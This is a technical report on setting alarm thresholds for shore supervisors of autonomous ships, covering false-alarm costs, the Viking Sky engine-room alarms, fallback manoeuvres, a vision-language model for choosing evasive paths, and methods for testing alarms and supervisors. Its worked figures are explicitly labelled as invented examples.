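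The result supports a high threshold, but it comes from a laboratory where both kinds of error were common. On the six ships, with the low threshold, each supervisor would experience a miss about once every 350 watches, or a year and a half of full-time work, but nearly three needless alarms per watch. Their compliance would be tested every day and their reliance hardly ever, so where misses are concerned, the more likely danger is that supervisors trust the silence too much. A miss could lead to a collision with a ferry, and news of one such collision might change how every supervisor in the centre treats a quiet screen.

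Evidence from professionals is more reassuring. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Wickens, Rice and colleagues examined 495 real alerts that had warned American air traffic controllers of aircraft getting too close. Forty-five per cent of the alerts were false. Control centres with more false alerts also had more unanswered alerts, but there was no sign that controllers ignored the true ones or answered them later. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

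This is the best evidence against a general cry-wolf effect, but it is only partly relevant to ships. The controllers could tell a true alert from a false one at a glance because they were already following the traffic, whereas the supervisor of six ships has not been following the ferry. Also, more than half of the controllers' alerts were true, compared with one in 50 in the fjord.

### When an early alarm stops being worth it

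The early alarm in the previous section averted 80 per cent of the loss, and the late one averted 30 per cent. Both figures assumed an answer. If the supervisor answers a share r₁ of the early alarms and r₂ of the late ones, the early alarm averts less when

r₁ × 0.8 < r₂ × 0.3.

With r₂ at 95 per cent, the break-even value of r₁ is 0.95 × 0.3 / 0.8, or about 36 per cent. Supervisors can therefore leave well over half of the early alarms unanswered before the late alarm does better. This calculation leaves out the burden of handling the alarms.

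In the laboratory, the students who heard 25 per cent true alarms answered about 25 per cent, below the 36 per cent break-even. The air traffic controllers showed no such fall for true alerts. The ship studies record muting, suppression and delay, but not the share of justified alarms that crews answered. A fall below the break-even is therefore possible, but none of these studies measured one among trained people doing their own job, and none of the experiments described here tested a rate as low as 2 per cent true alarms.

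In the earlier fjord example, the early alarm produced 50 false alarms for each justified one and the late alarm 15, so about 2 and 6 per cent of them were justified. If supervisors behaved like the students and answered exactly those shares of the alarms, the early alarm would avert 1.6 per cent of the loss and the late one 1.9 per cent. The late alarm would do slightly better, but neither would be useful. If supervisors really behave like this, changing the timing will not be enough, and the alarm will need a much better risk estimate or a quick way for supervisors to check each warning.

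Safety standards differ greatly in how far they let designers rely on people to answer alarms. According to Schliemann-Haug, the process-industry standard IEC 61511 normally allows a designer to claim that an alarm and the person who answers it reduce a risk by a factor of ten at most, which amounts to assuming that they fail at least one time in ten. IEC 62061, for factory machinery, doesn't allow designers to claim any risk reduction from alarms, because machine operators so often ignore them.

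The 36 per cent break-even also depends on how much of the loss the late alarm averts. If it averted 60 per cent instead of 30, the break-even would rise to 71 per cent. Of the two thresholds at the start of this section, the low one catches 95 per cent of the situations that need help and the high one 80 per cent. If their alarms come equally early and supervisors answer 95 per cent of those from the high threshold, the low one is worse once supervisors answer less than 80 per cent of its alarms. After ten times as many needless alarms, a drop from 95 to 80 per cent is much more plausible than a drop to 36.

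Supervisors may also answer every alarm but do so more slowly, as in the experiment where people waited before looking for the fault. With the response times assumed earlier, the early alarm sounded 367 seconds before the collision and the late one 230 seconds before. A supervisor who hesitates for an extra 137 seconds over the early alarm, perhaps to see whether it goes away like the others, has no more time to act than one who gets the late alarm.

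## Graded alarms, filters and what happens when nobody answers

Several designs are meant to give the supervisor fewer needless alarms without delaying justified ones. They grade the alarms, filter out brief ones, or have the ship act cautiously until a person answers.

### Two limits instead of one

A two-stage alarm posts a quiet notice at a low limit, perhaps a coloured mark beside the ship's name, and sounds an alarm that requires action at a higher one. With the two thresholds from the previous section, the six ships would post 8.6 needless notices a day, about 0.9 of which would become alarms. If a notice takes 20 seconds to check and an alarm takes five minutes, needless signals would take up about seven minutes of the supervisor's day, compared with 43 if every notice sounded an alarm.

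The high limit catches 80 per cent of the situations that need help and the low limit 95 per cent, so 15 per cent get a notice and nothing more. If the supervisor properly checks a share g of the notices, the hit rate is

80% + g × 15%.

At g = 0.5 it is 87.5 per cent. A supervisor who ignores the notices effectively has only the high threshold, and one who treats each notice as an alarm effectively has only the low threshold, with all the work it creates. The notice can also save time later, because a supervisor who has already looked at the ferry needs less than the assumed two minutes to understand the encounter when the alarm sounds.

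The second stage of a graded alarm has to be recognisable as more urgent than the first. The cruise ship Viking Sky had a "low" and a "low low" alarm for the lubricating oil of each diesel generator. According to the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's final report, *Loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky, Hustadvika, Norway* (2024), every alarm in the engine control room had the same priority, so an open refrigerator door ranked equally with an engine shutdown. A "low low" alarm sounded five minutes before the first generators stopped, and it was acknowledged and gone within eight seconds.

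Ships' bridges already have a better scheme, a 2010 IMO standard that sorts alerts into emergency alarms, alarms that need immediate action, warnings of conditions that may become hazardous, and cautions about anything out of the ordinary. A two-stage risk alarm would fit this scheme, with the first stage as a warning and the second as an alarm. Engine rooms had no equivalent standard, and NSIA recommended that Norway propose one.

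### Saying how sure the system is

A likelihood alarm tells the supervisor how probable it is that help is needed. With the low threshold, about 2 per cent of all alarms are justified, but that average hides a large difference:

| Risk estimate | Needless alarms per day | Chance that the supervisor is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two limits | 7.8 | 1 in 300 |
| Above the high limit | 0.9 | 1 in 7 |

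A supervisor with two alarms at once would know which to take first. But supervisors may neglect an alarm if its label accurately gives low odds of danger. At the costs assumed earlier, a timely response averts €1,276,000 in losses in one case out of 300, or about €4,250 per alarm, well above the €500 cost of an alarm. Yet someone who responds in proportion to the odds, as most of the students in the laboratory did, would ignore nearly all of these alarms. Stating the possible consequence, such as a collision with a passenger ferry, beside the odds may help.

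The stated likelihood must also be accurate. Porathe, in *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, sketches a screen that gives the ship's chosen turn a certainty index of 98. A supervisor can rely on that figure only if about 98 of every 100 turns with that score succeed, and the company needs records of many encounters to check this.

### Delays, gaps and groups

A delay filter holds back an alarm until the estimate has stayed above the limit for a set time. The table uses the €625 limit, one invented value every 30 seconds and a 60-second delay.

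| Time | Expected risk cost | Without a delay | With a 60-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | €400 | Quiet | Quiet |
| 0:30 | €900 | Alarm sounds | Quiet |
| 1:00 | €450 | Alarm clears | Quiet |
| 1:30 | €500 | Quiet | Quiet |
| 2:00 | €700 | Alarm sounds | Quiet |
| 2:30 | €1,100 | Alarm stays on | Quiet |
| 3:00 | €1,800 | Alarm stays on | Alarm sounds |

The delay removes the spike at 0:30 and makes the real alarm a minute late. With the response times assumed earlier, moving an alarm from 367 to 307 seconds before a collision lowers the chance of a timely turn from 80 to 64 per cent.

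A second limit can recover part of that minute. If the alarm skips the delay whenever the estimate passes €1,000, it sounds at 2:30, and the €900 spike still doesn't trigger it. A spike of €1,100 would trigger it, however.

An estimate that hovers around the limit can also set off repeated alarms. With a limit of €625, values of €640, €610, €650, €600 and €640 would set off three alarms in two minutes. If the alarm comes on at €625 but switches off only below €500, the same values set off one. However, the alarm then stays on for a ship whose risk has dropped to €550, and a second hazard that appears in the meantime does not set off a new alarm.

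Grouping combines alarms with a common cause. At about 08:45 on the day of the Viking Sky accident, 88 tank-level warnings appeared and cleared within two minutes. NSIA traces them to a brief fault or pressure change at one of the sensors that all the tanks shared, so one line on the screen would have been enough. But grouping can also hide an alarm with a different cause, such as one for a tank that happens to run low in the same two minutes. When fog raises the risk on all six ships in the fjord, a grouped alarm should therefore still list the ships, starting with the one that has the least time left.

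### The oil alarms on the Viking Sky

The alarms from the morning of 23 March 2019 are a good test of what a delay would remove. Porathe's account in the first section, based on an interim report, gives 18 oil alarms between five and nine o'clock. The final report lists four low-level alarms, all for the tank of generator four.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:02 | Low oil level, generator four |
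| 07:04 | Low oil level, generator four |
| 09:04 | Low oil level, generator four, twice within a minute |
| 13:37 | Low oil pressure, generator four |
| 13:40 | "Low low" oil level, generator one |
| 13:45 | Generators four and two shut down |
| 13:58 | Blackout |

Every alarm before the shutdowns cleared within a minute. As the ship rolled, the oil moved about in the tanks, so the readings kept crossing the limit and coming back. To deal with this, the system already delayed low-level alarms, by 5 to 15 seconds according to settings recorded in 2017 and three days after the accident. A delay of 60 seconds would probably have silenced all four morning alarms. If it had also applied to the two afternoon alarms, it would probably have silenced those too, and the engineers' first sign of trouble would have been the loss of two generators.

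The real filter was short enough to let the alarms through, but the engineer on watch acknowledged each one and took no further action. The system removed each alarm from the screen once the level recovered, and nobody mentioned the alarms at the change of watch. About 50 alarms had sounded in one four-hour watch and 150 in the next, which was normal for the ship.

The engineers also had reason to doubt the readings. That morning the sensor showed 1.9 cubic metres in the tank of generator four, while a manual measurement gave 3.0. They trusted the manual figure, but nobody had told them how much oil the tank should hold, and 3.0 cubic metres was too little for a storm. NSIA concludes that the accident would probably not have happened if the tanks had been filled to the highest level the engine maker recommended.

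A better filter would count brief alarms as well as silencing them. A rule that reports any tank with three low-level alarms in six hours would have triggered at 09:04, more than four and a half hours before the first shutdown. The drawback is that the level alarms often sounded in bad weather, and the rule would have reported many of those occasions too. For the ship in the fjord, a similar filter would notify the supervisor when the collision risk had briefly passed the limit three times in an hour. A single spike doesn't need the supervisor's attention, but a series may mean that a sensor is failing or that the ship keeps passing other vessels too closely.

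### Limits that change

A fixed alarm limit is a compromise between what suits the open sea and what suits a harbour entrance. A ship can lower its limit where it has little room to manoeuvre, or where a mistake could involve a ferry, and raise it again elsewhere. The chart supplies most of the information needed to do this. Adjusting for traffic is harder, because a lower limit in a crowded fairway produces most of its extra alarms when the supervisor is busiest.

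A heavy workload is a reason both to raise the limit and to lower it. If each alarm costs €1,500 instead of €500 because the supervisor is busy, the cost rule raises the limit from €625 to €1,875. But a busy supervisor also takes longer to answer and so needs the alarm sooner, which requires a lower limit. No single limit meets both needs, so a company does better to pass the alarm to a colleague or have the ship slow down early.

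Porathe would plan for part of this in advance with operator readiness levels, which set a maximum response time for each period of a shift. An operator might watch six ships in open water for a few hours, then give one ship full attention through a narrow passage. The ship can use the current level to allow for the expected response time when calculating how early to call.

People also change limits. On the Viking Sky, any engineer could alter an alarm setting, and the system didn't record who changed it or why. In 2017 the low-level limit for generator four was 3.0 cubic metres. It must have been below 1.9 by the day of the accident, because the tank was at that level without an alarm. NSIA believes the crew lowered the limits, probably to reduce the number of alarms. Each reduction also gave the engineers less warning. The management company now logs all changes and requires approval for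 them, and an engineer taking over a watch must ask about altered or suppressed alarms.

A ship that adjusts its own limits needs the same kind of record. Otherwise a supervisor cannot tell whether a silent ship is safe or has just raised its limits.

### Buying time with a fallback manoeuvre

If the supervisor is busy or away from the desk, or the data link is down, the ship needs a fallback manoeuvre that it can carry out alone. The draft IMO code that Christensen and colleagues worked from requires a ship that leaves its operating limits to enter a predefined fallback state and notify the operator. The operator must be able to override the navigation system at any time, and the system may not change the voyage plan without approval.

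Suppose the ship in the fjord detects something it can't identify 1.1 km ahead, perhaps a boat at anchor with a divers' flag. At 12 knots it would get there in 180 seconds, and the supervisor would respond in time in only 8 per cent of cases. If the ship instead slows evenly to 4 knots over two minutes as soon as it raises the alarm, it takes about seven minutes to reach the boat. This increases the time budget from 90 to 330 seconds and the chance of a timely response from 8 to 88 per cent. But a ship steers poorly at low speed, and if the turn then takes 180 seconds, the chance is 71 per cent.

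The fallback also changes the best threshold. In the earlier example where nine ferries out of ten turned away within two minutes, an immediate alarm had an expected cost of €1,230. Suppose that slowing down costs €200 and lets the supervisor still avert 80 per cent of the loss after the wait. Waiting then costs

€200 + 0.1 × (€500 + 0.2 × €36,500) = €980,

so the ship should slow down and hold the alarm back. In a narrow channel where it cannot safely slow down, the share might fall to 60 per cent. Waiting would then cost €1,510, and the ship should call at once. The same estimate of risk therefore justifies an alarm in one place and a short wait in the other.

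If the six ships slowed for each of the 8.6 needless notices a day, the delays would cost about €1,700 a day, and other vessels would have to cope with ships slowing for no visible reason.

The right fallback depends on where the ship is. Designers of the MUNIN project wanted a ship to stop if it lost its link to shore. Porathe argues that with no other vessel within 30 nautical miles, it might as well carry on for a while. In a busy lane of the English Channel, it should check for ships coming up on its starboard quarter, leave the lane, and only then stop, using recorded radio messages and the proper signals to warn others. He also proposes running a copy of the ship's decision program ashore. During a short loss of contact, the copy would show the supervisor what the ship is probably doing, though it would soon be out of date.

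Even a sensible fallback can fail in bad weather. After the blackout, the Viking Sky's crew dropped both anchors, but neither held, and the ship drifted towards the shore at about 4 knots. If the engineers had not restored power, it would have run aground before the first helicopter or the first tug arrived. No fallback gives much time to a ship without propulsion off a rocky coast, so the alarm has to come while the engines are still running.

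### Semantic Lookout

Christensen and colleagues built Semantic Lookout, a system that chooses a fallback manoeuvre when the right action depends on what something in the scene means. After an alert, the system takes one picture from a forward camera, marks the water, and draws up to 15 short, straight paths that stay clear of everything else. A vision-language model, a program trained on images and text, receives the picture with the paths numbered and selects either a path or the option to hold position. The vessel follows the selected path at 1 knot until the operator takes the joystick or the alert clears. If the model gives no valid answer in time, the vessel holds position and notifies the operator.

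The researchers tested models from 2025 on 40 harbour scenes. Twenty showed a real divers' flag or a real person in the water, and in the other twenty an image generator had added a fire or a warning sign. Each model described the danger, and another language model scored the description from 0 to 1 by comparing it with a short one written by a person. A fast model scored 0.83 in just under six seconds, and the best score, 0.87, took 30 seconds or more. At 12 knots a ship covers about 35 m in six seconds and 185 m in 30, so the faster answer is probably more useful for an alarm. The models recognised fires easily but failed most often on the divers' flag, the sort of sign that motivated the work.

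Choosing a path was harder than describing the danger. At least 11 people rated the paths in each scene, and a choice counted as acceptable if 60 per cent of them accepted it. The table compares two simple rules with the best model, which took about 16 seconds per answer and decided by majority over three answers. Brackets show 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Method | Acceptable choice | Among the raters' best choices |
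|---|---|---|
| Best model | 68% (52–80) | 48% (33–63) |
| Always hold position | 45% (31–60) | 38% (24–53) |
| Always go furthest to starboard | 50% (35–65) | 13% (5–26) |

The model did better than either rule, but in about a third of the scenes it made a choice the raters did not accept. The intervals for acceptable choices overlap. The researchers also picked this model as the best of about 20 models and settings on the same 40 scenes, which inflates its score.

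In a simulation of the ten fire scenes, the chosen paths took the vessel 3.5 m further from the fire on average after a minute, while keeping course brought it 4.3 m closer. One scene accounted for more than half of the total gain, so the average is a poor guide to a typical fire.

The trial on the water used a small research vessel in a sheltered harbour for five runs, all with a divers' flag. After each alert, the model took about 30 seconds to choose a path, the vessel began to follow it, and an operator ashore took over and brought the vessel to the dock. The chain from alert to handover therefore works on a real vessel, but the trial gives no information about false or late alarms because the researchers raised each alert by hand. A slow craft starting from rest is also an easier case than an 80 m ship at 12 knots.

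### Getting the supervisor into the picture

The fallback gives the supervisor time, and a good screen should reduce how much they need. To do this, Porathe proposes a "quickly getting into the loop display", an earlier version of the countdown screen from the first section. It should show the situation at a glance, along with the ship's interpretation of it and planned action, and let the supervisor choose a different action with a click. In his sketch of a crossing, a solid green line shows the ship's planned turn. Dashed green lines show other turns that the collision regulations allow, and yellow and red lines show turns that break them.

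The screen also states what the ship will do if the countdown runs out. The ship may start its preferred manoeuvre immediately and let the supervisor overrule it. Porathe wants to avoid a repeat of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when the autopilot lost its speed readings and handed control to pilots who did not understand what was happening. He intends the display for decisions one to ten minutes ahead, and leaves split-second decisions to the ship.

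The display depends on the ship's own diagnosis. If the ship fails to detect a problem, the screen never opens, and if it misdiagnoses one, the screen fills with irrelevant information and the supervisor loses time.

No measurements support the claim that this display shortens the response. Porathe describes the work as desk research during the pandemic, without interviews or user tests. The ferry simulator in Trondheim offers some indirect evidence, since people did worse without decision support. In the five harbour runs, operators divided their attention between the map and the camera picture. They asked Christensen and colleagues for hazard labels and the ship's path in the camera view, shorter text, and a permanent sign of who was in control. Those requests fit Porathe's design, but nobody measured whether meeting them made the operators faster.

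## How thresholds are tested

A company that sets the alarm limit for the ship in the fjord at €625 per ten minutes is predicting how many alarms the supervisor will get, how many real dangers the alarms will catch and how early they will come. It can test that prediction on a computer, in a bridge simulator or at sea. More realistic tests capture more of what can go wrong, but they cover fewer encounters because each one costs more to test.

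### Replaying traffic at many limits

The easiest test is to run the risk model on recorded traffic. The designer adds a simulated autonomous ship to the recording, on its route, and stores the model's risk estimate every few seconds. The designer applies the thresholds afterwards, so one replay is enough to compare dozens of them. The model must receive only data the ship would have had at the time. If it also receives a ferry's later track, it will predict the ferry's turn perfectly and raise far fewer false alarms than it would at sea.

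Designers can count false alarms using recordings of real voyages, because nearly all recorded encounters ended safely. Few misses can be counted this way, because the crews prevented most of the accidents that the alarm should warn of. If a designer adds another ship to a recording, the recorded vessel can't react to it. To count misses, the designer simulates voyages, adds faults such as a dead radar, and lets the ship's own collision avoidance run without a supervisor intervening. If the ship then passes another vessel closer than an agreed distance, it needed help and the alarm should have sounded.

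The table gives invented results for the six ships. Its last column counts only alarms that came at least 367 seconds before the collision, the warning time that gave an 80 per cent chance of a timely turn.

| Limit per ten minutes | Needless alarms per day | Hit rate | Hit rate with enough warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| €300 | 20 | 97% | 90% |
| €625 | 8.6 | 95% | 81% |
| €1,250 | 3 | 89% | 62% |
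| €2,500 | 0.9 | 80% | 35% |

Raising the limit from €625 to €2,500 lowers the ordinary hit rate by 15 percentage points, but it lowers the hit rate that counts only alarms with enough warning by 46 points.

Simulated voyages are least reliable for testing how well a ship's software detects objects. *Assessing autonomous ship navigation using bridge simulators enhanced by cycle-consistent adversarial networks* points out that a simulator that looks real to a navigator may not be realistic enough to test a program that detects and classifies objects. The paper proposes using a neural network to convert the simulator's pictures before the detection program processes them. This might help with ships and buoys, but if the conversion blurred a small divers' flag, the program would miss a flag in the test that it would detect at sea. Sharpening the flag would hide a real failure to detect it.

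### Searching for failures

Most randomly chosen voyages are uneventful, so random testing wastes nearly all of its computing time. *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic* (2022) describes an automated method in which each requirement is written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold over time, so that a computer can score every simulation.

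A requirement for the ship might be that its distance d(t) from the ferry never falls below 200 m. The score is the smallest margin during the voyage:

margin = min over t of (d(t) − 200 m).

If the closest approach must be at least 200 m, an approach of 260 m has a margin of +60 m, and one of 150 m fails with a margin of −50 m. Similarly, if an alarm must sound at least 367 seconds before any collision, one that sounds 400 seconds ahead has a margin of +33 seconds, and one that sounds 300 seconds ahead has a margin of −67 seconds.

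The Gaussian process is a statistical model that uses the finished simulations to predict the margin in untested scenarios and estimate how uncertain each prediction is. Suppose it predicts a margin of 40 seconds for two untested encounters, with a standard deviation of 15 seconds for one and 30 for the other. The 95 per cent range for the more certain prediction is about 11 to 69 seconds, so that encounter probably passes. The other range, about −19 to 99 seconds, extends below zero, so the tester should simulate that encounter next.

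Johansen and colleagues used temporal logic and Gaussian processes to check their supervisory risk controller against safety and performance requirements. They also compared its behaviour with data from an existing crewed ship on two coastal routes and found the similar speed and manoeuvring mentioned earlier. The comparison is good evidence that a controller with a risk model can sail a ship roughly as a crew does. But neither test covers the supervisor's alarm, because a ship could keep to sensible speeds along the whole coast and still alert the supervisor 20 times, or fail to alert them when it should.

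Extending the comparison to the alarm would take little extra work, because the controller already computes the risk. A researcher could apply a range of risk limits to the same two routes and count the alarms at each limit. If the crewed voyages were uneventful, all of those alarms would be needless.

The hit rate from a search for failures is a poor forecast of how an alarm will perform on ordinary voyages, because the search concentrates on difficult encounters. An alarm that catches 70 per cent of those may catch 95 per cent of the dangers on an ordinary voyage. To forecast performance, the tester has to weight each encounter by how often it occurs. Adaptive stress testing, which *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) cites for both aircraft and ships, addresses part of this problem by using reinforcement learning to look for likely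 failures instead of all possible ones.

Torben's doctoral thesis (2023) notes that shipping has no tradition of using mathematical methods of this kind, although other safety-critical industries do. These methods can also supplement simulation, which always leaves gaps between the cases tested. *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design* (Glomsrud, 2024) applies formal contracts to an autonomous ferry's collision avoidance and uses simulation to check that the system meets them. In a contract, one part of a system guarantees a result as long as certain assumptions hold. For example, an alarm could guarantee 367 seconds of warning as long as the tracking system measures the ferry's course to within 3 degrees. Testers can then check the alarm and the tracking separately.

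A formal requirement can also be used to trigger an alarm. According to *Digital-physical testbed for ship autonomy studies in the Marine Cybernetics Laboratory basin* (2025), Krasowski and colleagues monitored a navigation rule while a simulated vessel was under way. Their monitor predicts where the vessel could go and calculates bounds on the margin by which it meets the rule, allowing for errors in the model. A ship could alert its supervisor when the lower bound drops below zero, though someone would still have to count how often that happens on a normal day.

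### Changing the probabilities and costs

The replay uses one set of probabilities and costs, many of them guesses. A sensitivity test checks whether changing them would change the ship's decision. Even a large change in the estimate does not affect the decision if the estimate stays on the same side of the limit.

Suppose the estimates of an accident's probability, its average cost and the cost of an alarm are each within a factor of three of the true value, with 95 per cent confidence, and their errors are independent. Together, these errors can shift the comparison with the limit by a factor of up to 6.7. The table applies this range to four versions of the fjord encounter from earlier sections.

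| What the ship does | Expected risk cost | Decision at €625 | Chance that the true figures would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds course and speed | €3,650 | Alarm | 3% |
| Slows down | €2,055 | Alarm | 11% |
| Turns early, with a 5% chance that the turn fails | €770 | Alarm | 41% |
| Turns early, and the turn is certain to work | €620 | Quiet | 50% |

Errors in the inputs are fairly unlikely to change the alarm decision for a ship that does nothing. Once the ship has made its own manoeuvre, they make the decision nearly random. This is a problem for the principle that the alarm should use the risk remaining after the ship has acted, because many encounters will then lie near the limit. The principle can still be right, but it requires more accurate inputs.

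A designer can run the same test on a year of replayed traffic, changing one value in the network at a time. If tripling the chance of late detection in fog raises needless alarms from 8.6 to 20 a day, and tripling the failure rate of the positioning system adds none, the company should spend its money on measuring how often detection is late in fog.

Researchers can vary the quality of the sensors in the same way. Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Collision Avoidance Robustness to Establish Situational Awareness Requirements*, use a traffic simulator to analyse how well collision avoidance works as the information it receives gets better or worse. If collision avoidance starts to fail when the ship's estimate of the ferry's position is off by more than, say, 100 m, the alarm should sound before the error gets that large.

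A sensitivity test can't reveal a cause that the network leaves out. If the network has no entry for radio conversations, for example, changing its other entries won't show that those conversations matter.

### Comparing the estimates with what happened

A calibration test checks whether the ships' risk estimates are accurate, whereas a sensitivity test shows how much an error in them would matter. The tester groups periods by estimated risk and compares the predicted number of accidents in each group with the actual number. For example, if 1,000 ten-minute periods each have an estimated 1 per cent chance of an accident, about ten should end in one when nobody intervenes.

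The invented results below cover about eight and a half months of the six ships' voyages, replayed in a simulator.

| Estimated probability | Periods | Predicted accidents | Simulated accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 200,000 | 20 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 20 | 36 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 5 |
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 2 |

The predicted and actual totals are both 55, but the periods that the network rated at 0.1 per cent went wrong almost twice as often as predicted. The probability limit for a collision was 0.04 per cent, so if a ship raises no alarm at an estimate of 0.03 per cent, the true probability may be above the limit.

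A tester can detect large errors with a moderate number of periods. Suppose the true accident rate in periods rated at a 1 per cent risk is only a third of that. In a test of 1,000 such periods, the tester would have about a 76 per cent chance of seeing four accidents or fewer. If the estimate were right, that chance would be only 3 per cent. The same test for periods rated at 0.1 per cent needs 10,000 periods.

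The designer needs the hit rates and false-alarm rates from the replay as well as good calibration. If one period in 5,000 needs help, a network that gives every period a 0.02 per cent chance of needing it is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can make its alarm useful.

Calibration is hard to check at sea because supervisors step in when they hear an alarm. If the network gives each of 100 periods a 10 per cent chance of an accident and all of them end safely, either the network overestimates the risk or the supervisor prevented about ten accidents. One way to find out is to copy the situation at the moment of each alarm into a simulator and let it continue without the supervisor. The reliability of the result depends on how accurately the simulator models the ferry.

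None of the networks described earlier has passed a test of this kind on a working ship. *Towards an online risk model for autonomous marine systems (AMS)* sets out criteria for judging whether a live risk model is valid, but it uses them to compare methods of hazard analysis and does not compare estimates with outcomes.

### Testing the supervisor

A computer can test when the alarm sounds, but testing what a supervisor does next requires people. A company can talk through a hand-over with the operators before building a simulator test. *Human‑centred risk assessment for a land‑based control interface for an autonomous vessel* describes a workshop about a vessel that requests help from an operator ashore. The workshop identified several problems, including missing procedures, no emergency plan and no alarm philosophy, which is a written statement of what deserves an alarm and how the operator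 should respond. Without an alarm philosophy, testers have no agreed way to decide which alarms were needless.

In a Norwegian simulator experiment published in 2024, researchers measured whether deck officers intervened when they should have. They chose eight scenarios from 1,010 real ferry crossings in Storfjorden, which is three to four nautical miles wide there and has ferries leaving every half hour. Seven officers each completed all eight scenarios in random order, for a total of 56 runs. The simulated ship was an 80 m container feeder, the same length as the ship in the example.

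Each run began with a notice that the ship had detected a possible conflict. The officer then came onto the simulated bridge and saw a chart with the original route and the ship's proposed detour. The manoeuvre started one to two minutes after the notice unless the officer took over. Some proposals were dangerous or just poor, and in some scenarios the ship proposed to keep its course and speed. The researchers had drawn all the manoeuvres beforehand, so the experiment did not test a real navigation program.

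Independent experts decided in advance whether an officer should intervene in each scenario. The researchers' method excludes any scenario on which the experts disagree. This gives each run a clear correct answer, but it also removes the encounters in which a supervisor would find the decision hardest.

The researchers scored the officers on three measures:

- Sensitivity is the share of runs needing intervention in which the officer intervened in time.
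- Specificity is the share of runs needing no intervention in which the officer left the ship alone.
- Accuracy is the share of all runs in which the officer did the right thing.

All three figures were the same because the officers intervened needlessly as often as they failed to intervene when needed. The match also means that four scenarios needed intervention and four did not, with 28 runs of each. One officer intervened in seven of the eight scenarios, which caught all four bad manoeuvres but also interrupted three good ones. In one scenario, five of the seven officers intervened needlessly. Together these results include at least seven needless interventions, since one may be counted in both. The shared figure was therefore at most 75 per cent, or 21 of 28, compared with the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss.

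Results differed greatly between scenarios. In one, all seven officers intervened and were right to. Another had five needless interventions and an accuracy of 0.29. In that scenario, a ferry that should have kept its course gave way to a larger cruise ship, so the traffic did not follow the rules the officers expected. Two of the needless interventions brought the ship dangerously close to another vessel, and interviews showed that the officers hadn't noticed.

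A needless alarm can therefore cause an accident as well as waste time, and the €500 assumed earlier as the cost of an alarm did not include the risk of an accident. If only one needless alarm in 1,000 led a supervisor into an average collision, the cost of each needless alarm would rise by €1,595, and the limit would have to rise to about four times its present level.

Officers who said they understood the ship's reasoning were no more accurate than those who did not. Some reacted very fast, the quickest after 15 seconds. Several officers who intervened unnecessarily said they wanted to carry out the manoeuvre at once instead of waiting. A button to approve the ship's plan immediately would have let them do so without taking control.

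This experiment is closer to a supervisor's actual decision than the takeover-time studies are, because the right answer was sometimes to do nothing. It is of little help in deciding where to set a threshold. A challenging situation followed every notice, so there were no false alarms, and the officers did not sit through hours of quiet or grow tired of needless calls. Half of the scenarios required intervention, compared with one period in 5,000 in the fjord example. Each officer handled only one ship. The researchers chose the one-to-two-minute window as a compromise between accurate notices and time to think, and did not compare it with others.

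The samples were also small, with 28 runs of each kind. The runs were not independent, because the same seven officers and the same few scenarios recurred. Even if they had been, a score of 21 out of 28 would fit a true rate anywhere from 57 to 87 per cent.

The experiment measures how well supervisors respond to a good alarm. If an alarm catches 95 per cent of dangers and supervisors respond correctly to 75 per cent of those, the system handles only 71 per cent of all dangers. The share should be higher on ordinary voyages, because the researchers picked difficult crossings and the officers did well in the simple ones.

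### Why a clean record proves little

Suppose a company tests its alarm on 50 dangerous encounters and it catches all of them. The miss rate could still be almost 6 per cent. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

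(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

To show that the miss rate is below 1 per cent, the company needs about 300 dangerous encounters without a miss. One miss raises the number to about 470, and two raise it to about 630.

In ordinary service, the six ships need help about once every six days, so collecting 300 such encounters would take nearly five years. Showing that the miss rate is below 5 per cent takes 60 cases, or about a year. By then the company will probably have changed the software, and the earlier cases may no longer count.

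The cases also have to be independent. Three hundred copies of one crossing with slightly different speeds mostly repeat the same test. Results from the same person may also be related, because a careless supervisor may make the same mistake repeatedly. If ten supervisors each handle 30 cases and the results within each person have a correlation of 0.1, the 300 cases provide only as much information as about 77 independent ones. The bound on the miss rate then rises from 1 to about 4 per cent.

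A company can shorten the work by testing the alarm and the supervisor separately. Computers can simulate thousands of dangerous encounters overnight to show whether and when the alarm sounds, so supervisors are needed only to measure how often and how fast they respond. The simulations can include as many dangers as possible because repeated alarms don't affect the software. Supervisors need to face long stretches of needless alarms between dangers, because the tests are supposed to measure the effect of those alarms.

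### A test that would settle a threshold

To choose between two thresholds, a company would have to have supervisors work full watches with six ships and a realistic number of needless alarms. The ships' real risk model should trigger the alarms, rather than a researcher. Each supervisor should work with both thresholds, in random order, for some weeks each. A few dangers should occur without an alarm, to test whether the supervisors notice them.

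For every danger, testers need one record that runs from the first sign of trouble to the end of the encounter. It should show when the alarm sounded, when the supervisor looked at the right ship, when they acted and how close the vessels came. Warning time and outcome have to come from the same run, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a bad result came from a late alarm or from a supervisor who had enough time but no longer trusted the system. Testers should also watch the other five ships, because much of the harm an alarm causes comes from neglect of those ships.

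A test that compares two alarm thresholds would need many dangers. Suppose supervisors resolve 80 per cent of dangers in time at one threshold and 65 per cent at the other. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference, testers would need about 135 dangers at each threshold, even if all the dangers were independent.

| How often a danger occurs | Watches needed for both thresholds | Watches for each of 40 supervisors |
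|---|---|---|
| Once in 17 watches, as in the example | about 4,700 | 117 |
| Once in 4 watches | 1,080 | 27 |

A test that presents supervisors with one danger every four watches is expensive but possible. They would then hear about 12 needless alarms for each justified one, instead of the 53 they would hear at the realistic rate, so the results would make the lower threshold look better than it is. Testing a smaller group at the realistic rate could show the size of this bias.

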